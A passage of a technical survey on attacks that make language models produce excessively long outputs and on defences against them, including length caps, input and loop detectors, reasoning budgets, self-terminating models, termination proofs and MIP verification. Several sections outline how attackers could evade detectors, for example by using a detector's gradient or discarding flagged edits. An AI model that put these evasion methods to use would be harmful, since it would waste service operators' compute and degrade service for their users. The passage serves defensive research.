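Feng and colleagues collected the configuration files of 20,543 public models on Hugging Face, of which 14,266 set a cap. The caps range from 8 to 16,896 tokens, and 63.44% are above 300. None of the files sets a time limit, which would depend on the hardware. If a file sets no cap, the software defaults to 20 tokens. For decoder-only models this default includes the prompt, so a prompt of more than 20 tokens leaves no room for an output.

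Caps are usually high because correct outputs vary so much in length. Feng and colleagues also measured 9.6 million Chinese-Russian sentence pairs from United Nations documents. The median Russian sentence had 42 tokens, so a cap of 42 would cut off about half of the translations. A cap of 90 would cut off about a tenth. A cap of 180, the length of the longest sentence, would limit an attack to about 4.3 times the median. A translator that handles only one kind of text can therefore have a fairly tight cap, but the translator whose outputs became 28 times as long after one token edit had a cap of 512.

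Scaling the cap to the length of the source sentence helps only partly. The ratio of Russian to Chinese sentence length had a median of 2.25, a 90th percentile of 5 and a maximum of 13.75. A cap of five times the source length would cut off a tenth of the translations and still let an attacker more than double the length of a typical one.

General-purpose models need a much higher cap. *Chatter Attack* uses a cap of 16,384 tokens and describes its generation settings as common for testing reasoning models, so a value near the top of the earlier survey is now ordinary. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a context window of 1 million tokens, which would allow much longer outputs if the operator set no lower cap. Its normal outputs are, on average, about 25 times as long on computer tasks as on school mathematics problems. A single cap for both has to be more than 25 times the average length of the mathematics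 answers, because many computer tasks need longer outputs than the average.

### What a loose cap costs

Suppose a service has a typical output of 200 tokens and a cap of 8,000. An attacked request can then produce up to 40 times as many tokens as a typical one. If 1% of requests run to the cap, the average output rises from 200 tokens to 278. If 10% do, it rises to 980, almost five times the normal length. Halving the cap to 4,000 would halve the attacker's maximum, but it would also cut off every legitimate output between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

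Memory use, added up over time, can grow faster than computing time. A model normally stores intermediate results for every token until the output ends, to avoid recomputing them. For an output 40 times as long, it stores up to 40 times as much and runs for 40 times as long. Leaving aside the prompt, that multiplies total memory use by 1,600.

Attackers can often push output length through much of the gap between its usual value and the cap. With the learned prefix that Manu and colleagues used, Phi-3 reached its 16,384-token cap almost half the time, compared with 2.3% without the prefix. However, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model never reached the cap. Its average output rose from 369 tokens to 2,055, so the cap overstates the effect this attack could have on that model.

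A cap on each output also doesn't limit the total work of an agent, a system in which a model calls tools and continues from their results. An agent that makes 50 calls, each capped at 8,000 tokens, can generate 400,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that this work can build up across tool calls while the final output still looks normal.

### Screening the input

An input detector is meant to reject an attack before the model generates anything. To build one, Feng and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a simple type of classifier, on the hidden states the model computes from its input. For each model and kind of edit, they used 1,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 attacks, training on 80% and testing on the rest.

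The detector's accuracy was close to 100% for most models and 83.65% at its lowest. It added at most 1% to the time and energy of normal generation. Feng and colleagues report no separate false-alarm rate, which matters because at least half of their test inputs were attacks, whereas attacks may be rare on a real service. If a detector catches 98% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary requests, and one request in 1,000 is an attack, about 95% of the requests it flags will be ordinary.

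The test attacks came from the same program as the training attacks, and that program wasn't designed to evade the detector. It already tests many edits and keeps the one with the longest output, so with a small change it could also discard the edits that the detector flags. An attacker who knows the detector's weights could also use its gradient to find edits it doesn't flag.

Another filter rejects text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns very low probability. This can catch prefixes made of unrelated words and fragments, but not attacks in ordinary language. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight existing defences on three attacks. The perplexity filter worked against an attack that used an optimised string of tokens, but failed against AutoDoS, which expands a request into a tree of related questions. Asking the model to inspect its input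 for signs of an attack worked against AutoDoS on every model tested, but failed when the attacker had instead tampered with the model's training data.

### Detecting loops

A loop detector can stop an attack during generation, before the output reaches the cap. *Breaking the Loop* (2025) bases its detector on which of the network's internal units are active at each token. When an output starts to repeat, these patterns become more like earlier ones, and the highest similarity between two tokens' patterns rises from about 0.85 to above 0.95. After the first 400 tokens, a small classifier checks these similarities at every new token. About 78% of replies in a collection of real conversations were shorter than 400 tokens.

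On six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, the detector caught an average of 82.9% of loops and wrongly flagged 2.6% of normal outputs. It caught every loop on one model but only 60% and 50% on two Llama 2 models. Each check took 0.36 milliseconds, compared with the roughly 14 to 25 milliseconds GPT-4o takes to produce a token.

Most of the remaining output comes from loops the detector misses. In the service with a cap of 8,000 tokens, suppose the detector stops 82.9% of attacks at 400 tokens and the others run to the cap. The average attack still produces about 1,700 tokens, or 8.5 times a typical output. If the detector stops 50% of attacks, the average is 4,200 tokens.

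*Breaking the Loop* did not test attackers who knew about the detector. Such an attacker could aim for long text that doesn't repeat. *Chatter Attack* already produces such text by making the model go over the same problem in new words. In its experiments, a simpler loop detector that looks only at the text caught fewer than 5% of the attacks. This detector flags an output if more than half of its four-token sequences are repeats, or if a compression program can shrink it to less than a tenth of its size.

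That study also used a 7-billion-parameter language model to judge whether each finished chain of reasoning was excessive. The judge missed up to 65.6% of attacks, because long reasoning caused by an attack looks much like the reasoning needed for a hard problem. The study gives no false-alarm rate for either method. Both methods examined only finished outputs, so they could block an account's later requests but couldn't recover the computation already used.

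### Defences on a simulated server

*Chatter Attack* compared these and other defences in a 3,000-second test on a server running the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One request in ten used the black-box version of the paper's attack, and the attacker had 20 accounts and five internet addresses. The table shows selected results.

| Defence | Requests in progress | Memory for stored tokens in use | Tokens per second |
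|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 0.1% | 78.8 |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 17.3% | 60.3 |
| Cap of 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 3.0% | 71.3 |
| Limits on each user's request rate | 16.4 | 16.3% | 56.0 |
| Blocking addresses, attacker uses one | 7.4 | 7.6% | 60.1 |
| Blocking addresses, attacker rotates | 19.3 | 18.7% | 52.9 |
| Perplexity filter | 11.0 | 11.3% | 58.8 |
| Text loop detector | 9.1 | 9.2% | 58.6 |
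| Reasoning judge | 6.2 | 5.9% | 67.5 |
| Stopping suspicious outputs early | 26.0 | 43.8% | 44.2 |

Lowering the cap from 16,384 to 8,192 tokens worked better than most of the specialised defences, but the attack still almost tripled the number of requests in progress. Rate limits barely helped because each attack is a single request that uses a lot of compute.

Some of the differences are probably due to chance. The loop detector led to only three account bans of 600 seconds each. If the attacks were spread evenly over the 20 accounts, these bans would have blocked about 3% of them, yet the number of requests in progress fell by almost half. Stopping outputs early apparently increased the load. The study's explanation is that later attacks used the freed capacity, but requests arrived at a fixed rate, so ending some early should not have had this effect.

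The attacker adapted to the defences only by rotating addresses and accounts. The study did not search for new prefixes that would get past the perplexity filter, the loop detector or the judge, so these results may overstate how well those defences would work against an attacker who did.

The system presented in *PD3F* instead gives each user a separate limit. It scores users by the running time, memory use and input and output lengths of their past requests. The limit is

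L = L_min + (score / starting score) · (L_max − L_min),

where L_min is twice the average output length and L_max is the general cap. Once an output passes L, the system adjusts the EOS logit to end it soon. In the example service, L_min is 400 and L_max is 8,000. A user whose score has fallen to half its starting value gets a limit of 4,200 tokens, while a new user gets the full 8,000. An attacker with many new accounts can therefore still make expensive first requests.

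Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that their system reduced the impact of attacks by at least 50%, with little disruption to ordinary users. They tested it on three earlier attacks, none of which was designed to get around it. *Chatter Attack* later ran it against its own white-box prefixes on GSM8K, and also tried two prompts that ask the model to reason briefly:

| Defence | Average attacked output | Compared with normal | Accuracy |
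|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,346 | 31.5 times | 70.4% |
| First brief-reasoning prompt | 7,809 | 18.4 times | 25.3% |
| Second brief-reasoning prompt | 5,088 | 12.0 times | 34.6% |
| *PD3F* system | 6,698 | 15.8 times | 55.9% |

All three defences made the outputs much shorter, but accuracy fell as well. The study's table has no results for these defences on ordinary questions, so it doesn't show how much they would reduce accuracy when there is no attack.

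### Predicting the right length

If a program could predict the correct length of each output, it could set a tight cap for each request. This worked well against the runaway transcripts that Keung and colleagues studied, but those came from ordinary recordings, not attacks. The length of a recording also limits how many words it can contain, whereas a short prompt can legitimately ask for a long answer.

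For reasoning models, the closest equivalent to a maximum length is a reasoning budget, which limits only the reasoning before the answer. *PACE* (2026) describes methods that cut the reasoning off and make the model answer directly. This is better than an ordinary length limit because the user still gets an answer, though it may be a worse one. The answer needs its own limit because it can also become too long.

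*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) distinguishes fixed budgets from methods that train a model to match its reasoning length to the difficulty of the question. A fixed budget has the same problem as a fixed cap, because it must leave enough room for hard questions. An adaptive budget can be tighter, but an attacker may be able to make an easy question look hard. The *Chatter Attack* prefix that one model wrongly treated as a cipher could also cause a program that estimates difficulty from the whole prompt to overestimate it.

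Attacks can also make outputs too short, which a maximum length does not prevent. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that current reasoning models lack robustness to manipulation of their thinking length, including attacks that make them reason too little. A defence that cuts reasoning short whenever a question looks easy could give attackers another way to cause this.

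*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) presents RADAR, a defence that tracks how the model's attention to the prompt and to its own output changes during reasoning. RADAR sorts the reasoning into four states and uses them to decide how to intervene. It treats excessive reflection separately from word-for-word loops. The evaluation measures whether the attack fails and whether useful reflection survives. Average output length alone would not show the latter.

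### Training models to write less

Training can make long outputs less likely without a separate detector, so it need not add computation when the model is in use. Developers can reward reasoning models for shorter correct answers or train them on concise examples. Another method, unlikelihood training, penalises repeated tokens. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey, later researchers have argued that such penalties may not fully correct the model's underlying bias towards repetition.

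Most of these methods aim to reduce the average length of ordinary outputs, but a lower average is little evidence of a shorter worst case. A model could halve its average from 400 tokens to 200 and still reach the maximum length on the same attacked inputs, which would double the ratio of attacked to ordinary output length. The survey therefore separates methods for efficiency from defences against attackers, and finds few defences designed for reasoning models that don't stop or for models that take images as input.

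*Inducing Overthink* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning may reward models for writing more when they are uncertain. It proposes penalising redundant text and training on questions with missing or contradictory information, so that models learn to ask for clarification or decline to answer. Both proposals follow from its attack results and have not been tested as defences.

Adversarial training is a more direct method. Developers search for inputs that cause long outputs and train the model to respond to them normally. The survey describes a version that restored the speed of systems processing continuous sensor data on small devices. For text generators, the search would take a lot of computation because each round of training would require many long outputs. The model would also learn only from the attacks that the search found, and a stronger search might find others. Ruling those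 out requires either a proof that covers every allowed input or a model designed to always stop.

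## Is a model certain to stop at all?

The weakest requirement on output length is that the model eventually stops, because this sets no maximum length. A model is called "tight" (or, in some papers, "consistent") if sampling from its full distribution stops with probability 1. Equivalently, the probabilities of all its finite outputs add up to 1. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) shows that if the sum is less than 1, the remaining probability belongs to outputs that never end.

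### Two models that may never stop

One of their examples has only two letters, and each output starts with "a". These are the probabilities of the next token:

| Last letter | a | b | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Once the model writes "b", it writes "b" forever. It therefore stops only if it reaches EOS before its first "b", which has probability

0.1 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …) = 0.1 / 0.3 = 1/3.

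If "b" instead led to another "b" with probability 0.9 and to EOS with probability 0.1, the model would be tight.

Softmax never gives EOS a probability of exactly zero, but that isn't enough to make a model tight, meaning certain to stop. One counterexample is a recurrent network with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Its only ordinary token is "a", whose logit rises by 1 at every step while the EOS logit stays at 0. At step t, counting from 0, EOS therefore has probability 1/(eᵗ + 1).

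| Step t | EOS probability at this step | Probability of having stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 69.3% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 69.9% |
| 9 | 0.012% | 70.2% |

EOS remains possible forever, but the model stops with a total probability of only about 0.702.

### How fast may the EOS probability fall?

Suppose the probability of EOS at step t is at least f(t), whatever the model has written so far. The probability that the output is still going after n steps is then at most

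(1 − f(1)) · (1 − f(2)) · … · (1 − f(n)) ≤ exp( −(f(1) + … + f(n)) ).

If the sum of the f(t) grows without limit, the right-hand side falls to zero, so the model is tight. In the ReLU example, the EOS probabilities add up to only about 0.96.

Du and colleagues also replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it. In that network, the EOS probability at step t is 1/(t + 1), counting from t = 1. It still falls towards zero, but so slowly that its sum over all steps is infinite, which makes the network tight. The probability that an output passes n steps is 1/(n + 1), so 1% of outputs pass 99 steps and about one in a million passes a million steps. The expected length is infinite, so tightness alone doesn't guarantee a finite average.

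### Transformers are tight

Du and colleagues prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, compute a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and update it layer by layer. The attention part of a layer bases each new vector on a weighted average of earlier ones, and an average cannot be larger than the largest vector in it, however many there are. The other parts of the layer apply a continuous function to each vector separately, which turns a bounded set of vectors into another bounded set. The final vectors therefore stay within limits that do not depend on the length of the text. This also bounds the logits, so the EOS probability never falls below a fixed positive number.

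The proof assumes that the vectors encoding each token's position are bounded and that the model uses softmax. It doesn't cover alternatives to softmax that can give a token a probability of exactly zero.

A recurrent network applies the same layer at every token, so its activations can keep growing, as in the ReLU example. Recurrent networks with a bounded activation function, such as tanh, are always tight.

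### What the guarantee says about length

A bound on the logits gives an explicit bound on the expected length. Suppose a model has V tokens, including EOS, and every logit lies between −B and B. EOS is least likely when its own logit is −B and all the others are B. For every input and every partial output, therefore,

P(EOS) ≥ e⁻ᴮ / ( e⁻ᴮ + (V − 1)eᴮ ) = 1 / ( 1 + (V − 1)e²ᴮ ).

If the EOS probability is at least q > 0 at every step, the model is still running after n steps with probability at most (1 − q)ⁿ. This bound falls to zero as n grows, so the model is tight, meaning it stops with probability 1. The expected number of steps is at most 1/q. The theorem in *Chatter Attack* instead uses a maximum EOS probability to derive a minimum expected length.

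With a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound is as follows:

| Largest logit, B | Expected number of steps is at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 370,000 |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| 10 | 2.4 × 10¹³ |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10²² |

At 80 tokens a second, 2.4 × 10¹³ steps would take about 9,600 years. Even when B is zero and all tokens are equally likely, the bound is 50,000 steps. To guarantee a 99% chance of stopping within 8,000 steps, the minimum EOS probability would have to be about 1 in 1,700, which is more than ten billion times the minimum for B = 10.

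The formula cannot be improved using V and B alone, because a model with an EOS logit of −B and all other logits at B would reach the bound exactly. A better bound needs more information about the weights or the inputs.

The guarantee holds whatever the preceding text is, so it covers any perturbation, including one that replaces the entire input. No attack can give a fully sampled transformer a positive probability of running forever. However, the guarantee does not rule out the long outputs that attackers have produced, or outputs billions of times longer.

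The bound also weakens as the temperature T falls, because dividing the logits by T replaces B with B/T. With B = 10 and T = 0.6, the bound rises to about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ steps. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding and the bound grows without limit.

### Decoding methods that never choose EOS

A tight model can run forever if the decoding method keeps excluding EOS. In the tight version of the two-letter model, for example, EOS always has a probability of 0.1 after the first letter, so full sampling produces ten letters on average. But greedy decoding produces "a" forever, because "a" has a probability of 0.7 each time. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.8 never stops either, because it keeps only "a" and "b" after an "a", and only "b" after a "b". Top-k sampling with k = 2 stops with probability 1, because it keeps EOS after a "b".

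Welleck and colleagues prove that greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling can also run forever. Their example is a recurrent network that is tight because it uses tanh activation. Part of its memory always holds positive numbers. The weights that turn these numbers into logits are positive for ordinary tokens and negative for EOS, so EOS has the lowest logit at every step. Another part records the tokens so far, so the predictions depend on the whole text. Any decoding method that always excludes the least likely token will run forever on this network with probability 1.

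This proves that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them. To test that, Welleck and colleagues trained two kinds of recurrent network on sentences from Wikipedia, with ten training runs for each. They gave each network the first ten tokens of a sentence and let it continue for up to 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. The table shows the percentage of outputs that reached the limit. The last two columns are for versions of the sampling methods that always keep EOS on the list.

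| Decoding | Tanh network | LSTM | Tanh, EOS kept | LSTM, EOS kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Greedy | 12.35 | 1.53 | – | – |
| Beam search, 2 candidates | 1.38 | 0.07 | – | – |
| Beam search, 4 candidates | 0.25 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

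The problem occurs mainly with greedy decoding, and beam search with just two candidates removes most of it. Welleck and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, a transformer with 117 million parameters, on a larger set of Wikipedia text. With greedy decoding, 37.91% of its outputs reached the limit of 500 tokens.

Some of GPT-2's outputs might have stopped soon after 500 tokens, the limit Welleck and colleagues chose to fit the available memory. The prompts were also ordinary text, so these rates don't show how often an attacker could cause the same failure.

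### Keeping EOS on the list

The simplest repair to top-k and nucleus sampling is to add EOS to the list of candidate tokens whenever it is missing. After rescaling, EOS has at least the probability that the model assigned it. If the model's logits are bounded, the proof of tightness therefore also applies to the decoding method.

If the model gives EOS a probability of 10⁻¹², adding it to the sampling list makes an endless output impossible in theory but hardly shortens the wait in practice. Welleck and colleagues note that sampling can still enter a repetitive cycle, although it must eventually leave it. They attribute the remaining long outputs in the table to the finite length limit. Adding EOS to the list also doesn't help greedy decoding, which takes only the top token.

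### Self-terminating models

For greedy decoding and beam search, Welleck and colleagues change the model itself. Their self-terminating model computes the EOS probability separately from those of the other tokens. At each step, the network produces a number σ between 0 and 1 − ε, where ε is a small constant that the designer sets. Counting steps from 0, the EOS probability at step t is

pₜ = 1 − σ₀ · σ₁ · … · σₜ.

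Each new factor is below 1, so the product shrinks and the EOS probability rises at every step. It is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ⁺¹. Once it exceeds one half, EOS is the most likely token and greedy decoding stops. This happens within about 0.69/ε steps.

The result sets a maximum output length for every possible input, and its proof is two lines long. With ε = 0.001, greedy decoding stops by step 693, regardless of the model's weights or how an attacker changes the prompt.

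The table shows the results for the tanh network. A lower perplexity means better predictions of real text.

| ε | Latest possible stop | Outputs reaching 1,500 tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | None | 12.35% | 186.4 |
| 0.0001 | Step 6,932 | 0.02% | 188.4 |
| 0.001 | Step 693 | 0% | 191.6 |
| 0.01 | Step 69 | 0% | 229.1 |

The zeros follow from the formula, since both models had to stop well before 1,500 tokens. The same is true of the self-terminating GPT-2, whose ε of 0.0025 forces greedy decoding to stop by step 277, before the limit of 500. Its perplexity rose 30%, from 20.92 to 27.25.

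The model predicts text less accurately because the minimum EOS probability also applies in the middle of a text, where EOS is wrong. With ε = 0.001, EOS has a probability of at least 9.5% at the 100th step, and texts generated by full sampling exceed 100 steps at most 0.64% of the time. Such a model cannot represent a collection of texts in which passages that long are common.

An external cap of 693 steps would give the same guarantee without affecting the model's predictions. A self-terminating model may have the advantage of learning to finish sentences earlier, instead of having them cut off. Welleck and colleagues found that its outputs were closer in length to real text. But an attacked output that reaches step 693 ends there whether or not the text is complete, just as it would with a cap.

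### Letting the EOS probability fall again

Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, object to the requirement that the EOS probability always rise. Suppose the training data contain "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl" equally often. After "boy", the EOS probability should be about one half. If the model continues with a comma, the EOS probability should drop to almost zero, but in a self-terminating model it can only go up.

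Their version keeps the rising minimum and lets the actual probability move freely above it:

pₜ = m(t) + (1 − m(t)) · λₜ, where m(t) = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ.

The step count t starts at 1, and the network sets λₜ between 0 and 1 at each step. With ε = 0.00001, the minimum EOS probability after five steps is 0.005%, so the EOS probability can be 50% after "boy" and nearly zero after the comma. The minimum still approaches 1 as t grows, so greedy decoding, beam search, top-k and nucleus sampling all eventually stop.

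Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 ten times in each version and recorded how often greedy decoding passed 1,000 steps:

| Model | ε | Latest possible stop | Outputs passing 1,000 steps | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | None | 27% | 20.72 |
| Revised | 0.00001 | Step 69,315 | 23% | 20.69 |
| Revised | 0.0001 | Step 6,932 | 22% | 20.86 |
| Revised | 0.0005 | Step 1,386 | 7% | 21.63 |

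Choi and colleagues conclude that their model prevents endless outputs while predicting text as well as an ordinary one. Both claims are correct, but at the setting with the best perplexity, the guarantee takes effect only after 69,315 steps, far beyond GPT-2's context window of 1,024 tokens. The share of outputs that hadn't ended within 1,000 steps fell from 27% to 23%, a smaller change than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 8 to 10 percentage points. Long outputs clearly decreased only at ε = 0.0005, which raised the perplexity by about 4%. At the same ε, the original self-terminating model had a perplexity of 21.80, about 5% above the ordinary model's.

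Changing the decoding method helped more than changing the model. With top-k sampling and k = 2, every version, including the ordinary GPT-2, ended its outputs within 1,000 steps.

### When no algorithm can decide

For some idealised models that aren't self-terminating, no program can determine from the weights whether the model always stops.

Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, prove this for recurrent networks with one layer, ReLU activation, softmax and rational weights. The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether the program eventually halts. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues turn any program into a network that simulates one step of it for every token it writes. The network has one ordinary token, "a", and works as follows:

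- While the program is running, the logit of "a" rises by 1 at each step and the EOS logit falls by 1. If the program never halts, the network stops with a probability of only about 14%.
- If the program halts after T steps, the EOS logit starts rising by 2 at each step. It eventually overtakes the logit of "a", and the network stops with probability 1.

The network is therefore tight if and only if the program halts, so an algorithm that could tell whether a network is tight would solve the halting problem. The same construction works for greedy decoding, because EOS becomes more probable than "a" just after step 3T + 5 if the program halts, and never does otherwise.

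Even when a network is tight, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues prove that no computable function of its size can bound the length of its most probable output. A small program can run for an extremely long time before it halts, and the most probable output of the corresponding network is even longer.

Transformers are always tight, meaning that they stop with probability 1 under full sampling, but they may never stop under greedy decoding. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers can carry out any computation if they may write unlimited intermediate text and always choose the highest-scoring token. The text serves as the memory of a simple machine with a few counters, and attention works out the value of each counter from the tokens written so far. Therefore, no algorithm can determine, for every such transformer and input, whether the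 output ends.

These transformers are idealised. They multiply their attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length, need a special encoding of relative positions to handle arbitrary inputs, and have no limit on context. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in their survey of such results, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that real context windows are bounded. They also report that the amount of intermediate text largely determines what a transformer can compute. If that text can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length, some idealised transformers solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time limited in the same way. Every such computation ends, so the halting problem does not arise.

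No method can determine for every network whether it stops, because the problem is undecidable. One can still prove that particular networks stop, such as the self-terminating models.

### Fixed limits and finite precision

If the maximum length K is fixed and the perturbation set is finite, the question is decidable, because checking each input takes at most K + 1 steps. The remaining difficulty is the number of inputs to check.

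Finite precision also makes eventual termination decidable. The ReLU network that simulates a program needs numbers that grow without limit, whereas a real computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. If a recurrent network's memory consists of 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each, it has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁴⁸¹⁶. Under greedy decoding, each state determines the next, so a network that has run for more steps than that without stopping must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same cycle forever. This settles the question in theory, but running that many steps is impossible in practice.

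Low-precision transformers can still simulate programs for a limited number of steps. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) constructs a separate transformer for each step limit. The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the limit, so a transformer of moderate depth can carry out a very long computation, and running it may be the quickest way to find out when it ends.

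Searching over inputs is hard even when the model generates no text. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) covers transformers that read a text and either accept or reject it. The problem is to decide whether a given transformer accepts any text, which is much like searching for a counterexample. This is undecidable for idealised transformers and texts of any length, but becomes decidable if the text has a maximum length or the transformer uses a fixed number of bits for each number.

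Decidable problems can still be intractable. With a maximum text length of n, the problem is NP-complete when running time is measured against n, so no known efficient method solves every case. Sälzer and colleagues prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard for fixed-precision transformers with arbitrary position encodings and no limit on text length, so no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the transformer's size. These results apply to methods that always give the right answer, and a method that sometimes answers "unknown" can be much faster.

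## How can one prove that no allowed change exceeds a length limit?

When an attack finds no long output, either none exists or the search missed it. To determine which, Wang and colleagues turn the search for a counterexample into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers for such problems examine or rule out every possibility, so with enough time they either find a counterexample or prove that none exists. Wang and colleagues believe this was the first formal method for checking recurrent models with variable output lengths.

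The program reproduces the model's computation. It has a variable for every pixel, network unit and logit, and its constraints force the unit and logit variables to take the values that the model would compute from the pixels, so the solver can choose only the picture.

### Encoding the picture and the network

Two linear inequalities keep each pixel variable within δ of the original pixel. Each output of a linear or convolutional layer is a sum of the layer's inputs multiplied by fixed weights, so one linear equation describes it.

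The ReLU function isn't linear. Let â be the number going in and a = max(â, 0) the number coming out, and suppose â always lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u. The program adds a binary variable d, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ â
- a ≤ u · d
- a ≤ â − l · (1 − d)

If d = 1, the second and fourth constraints force a to equal â, and the first then requires that â isn't negative. If d = 0, the first and third force a to be zero, and the second requires that â isn't positive. The fourth constraint then has no effect, because â − l is never negative. This is the big-M method, named after the large constant used to switch off a constraint. Here the constants are u and −l.

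Wang and colleagues compute the bounds with interval arithmetic. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, they use the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. If â = 2p − q, and both p and q lie between 0.4 and 0.6, then â lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A ReLU applied to â therefore never receives a negative number, so it needs no binary variable.

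Bounds that are wider than necessary still lead to the right answer, but more slowly. The solver first lets d take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives an optimum at least as high as the true one. With l = −3 and u = 5, the relaxed problem lets a reach 1.875 when â = 0, although the true value is 0. With l = −30 and u = 50, it lets a reach 18.75. If the relaxed optimum is too high to settle the question, the solver splits the problem into two cases, d = 0 and d = 1, and repeats the procedure on each.

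*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) confirms that how tight the bounds are affects the solver's speed. The method was already in use for networks that produce a single answer instead of a sequence. For such networks, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* reports a verifier 100 to 1,000 times faster than the previous best, because it uses tighter encodings and simplifies the problem before solving it.

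### Encoding greedy decoding

Wang and colleagues add a way to encode the choice of each token and its effect on the next step. Let o(y) be the logit of token y at some step, with EOS among the tokens. Let l(y) be a lower bound on that logit, and u the highest upper bound on any logit. The program has a variable m for the highest logit and a binary variable d(y) for each token, which is 1 if the model chooses that token:

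- m ≥ o(y) for every token y
- m ≤ o(y) + (u − l(y)) · (1 − d(y)) for every token y
- the d(y) add up to 1

For the chosen token, the second constraint becomes m ≤ o(y), so no other token can have a higher logit. For every other token, the right-hand side is at least u, so the constraint has no effect. At the third step of the "dogs bark" example, "and" has a logit of 2.4 and EOS has 2.6. Choosing "and" would require m to be at most 2.4 and at least 2.6, so the solver must choose EOS.

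The input to the next step is the sum, over all tokens y, of d(y) times the embedding of y. This sum is linear in d(y) because the embeddings are fixed. One d(y) is 1 and the rest are 0, so the sum equals the embedding of the chosen token. In the relaxed problem, the sum can be a blend of several embeddings, like the blended words in the gradient attack. The real model never receives such blends, so the solver has to split the problem into cases to rule them out.

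Each further decoding step repeats the decoder's constraints with new variables. To bound the next input, Wang and colleagues take the smallest and largest values across the embeddings of all tokens. These bounds cover every token, even when only one or two could have the highest logit, so they can be much wider than necessary. The bounds at later steps depend on them and can widen further.

### What the optimum establishes

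The solver looks for the allowed input whose smallest continuation margin is as large as possible:

max over x′ in S of min over t of ( max oₜ[z] − oₜ[EOS] ), where z is any token except EOS

The smallest margin matters because the output ends as soon as EOS scores highest at any step. To encode it, the program adds a variable s that can't exceed the margin at any step, and maximises s. Finding the highest-scoring ordinary token at each step takes another set of binary variables. Unlike the real model, the program keeps computing after EOS has scored highest, but the smallest margin is already negative by then, so the extra steps can't create a false counterexample.

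An output exceeds the limit K if the margin is positive at each of the first K + 1 steps, so the program needs K + 1 copies of the decoder. Wang and colleagues describe K copies. With K copies, a negative optimum still proves that the limit holds, but a positive one shows only that some output has at least K tokens, which the limit allows.

With K + 1 copies, a positive optimum gives a counterexample. The solution includes the altered picture, so anyone can check the counterexample by running the model once. A negative optimum proves that for every allowed picture, EOS scores highest at one of the first K + 1 steps, so the specification holds. If the optimum is zero, the answer depends on how the model breaks ties.

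The solver only needs to determine the sign of the optimum. The best input found so far gives a lower bound on the optimum, and the relaxed problems give an upper bound. The solver can stop once the lower bound is positive or the upper bound is negative. If time runs out while zero lies between the two bounds, the solver has not determined whether the limit holds for that picture.

### A one-dimensional example

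A simple example is a model with a single number x as its input and a single number h as its state. Its one ordinary token has logit h, and EOS always has logit 1. The state starts at h = x and falls by 0.4 after each step. For the original input, x = 1.2, the margin h − 1 is 0.2 at the first step and −0.2 at the second, so the output is one token long.

The claim to prove is that no input within δ of 1.2 gives more than one token. Since K = 1, the program covers two steps. It maximises s subject to these constraints:

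- 1.2 − δ ≤ x ≤ 1.2 + δ
- h₁ = x
- h₂ = h₁ − 0.4
- s ≤ h₁ − 1
- s ≤ h₂ − 1

The two margins are x − 1 and x − 1.4. The second is always smaller, so the output exceeds one token only if x is above 1.4. The solver's optimum is δ − 0.2, reached at the largest allowed input, x = 1.2 + δ.

| δ | Largest allowed x | First margin | Second margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | Limit proved |
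| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Counterexample, x = 1.5 |

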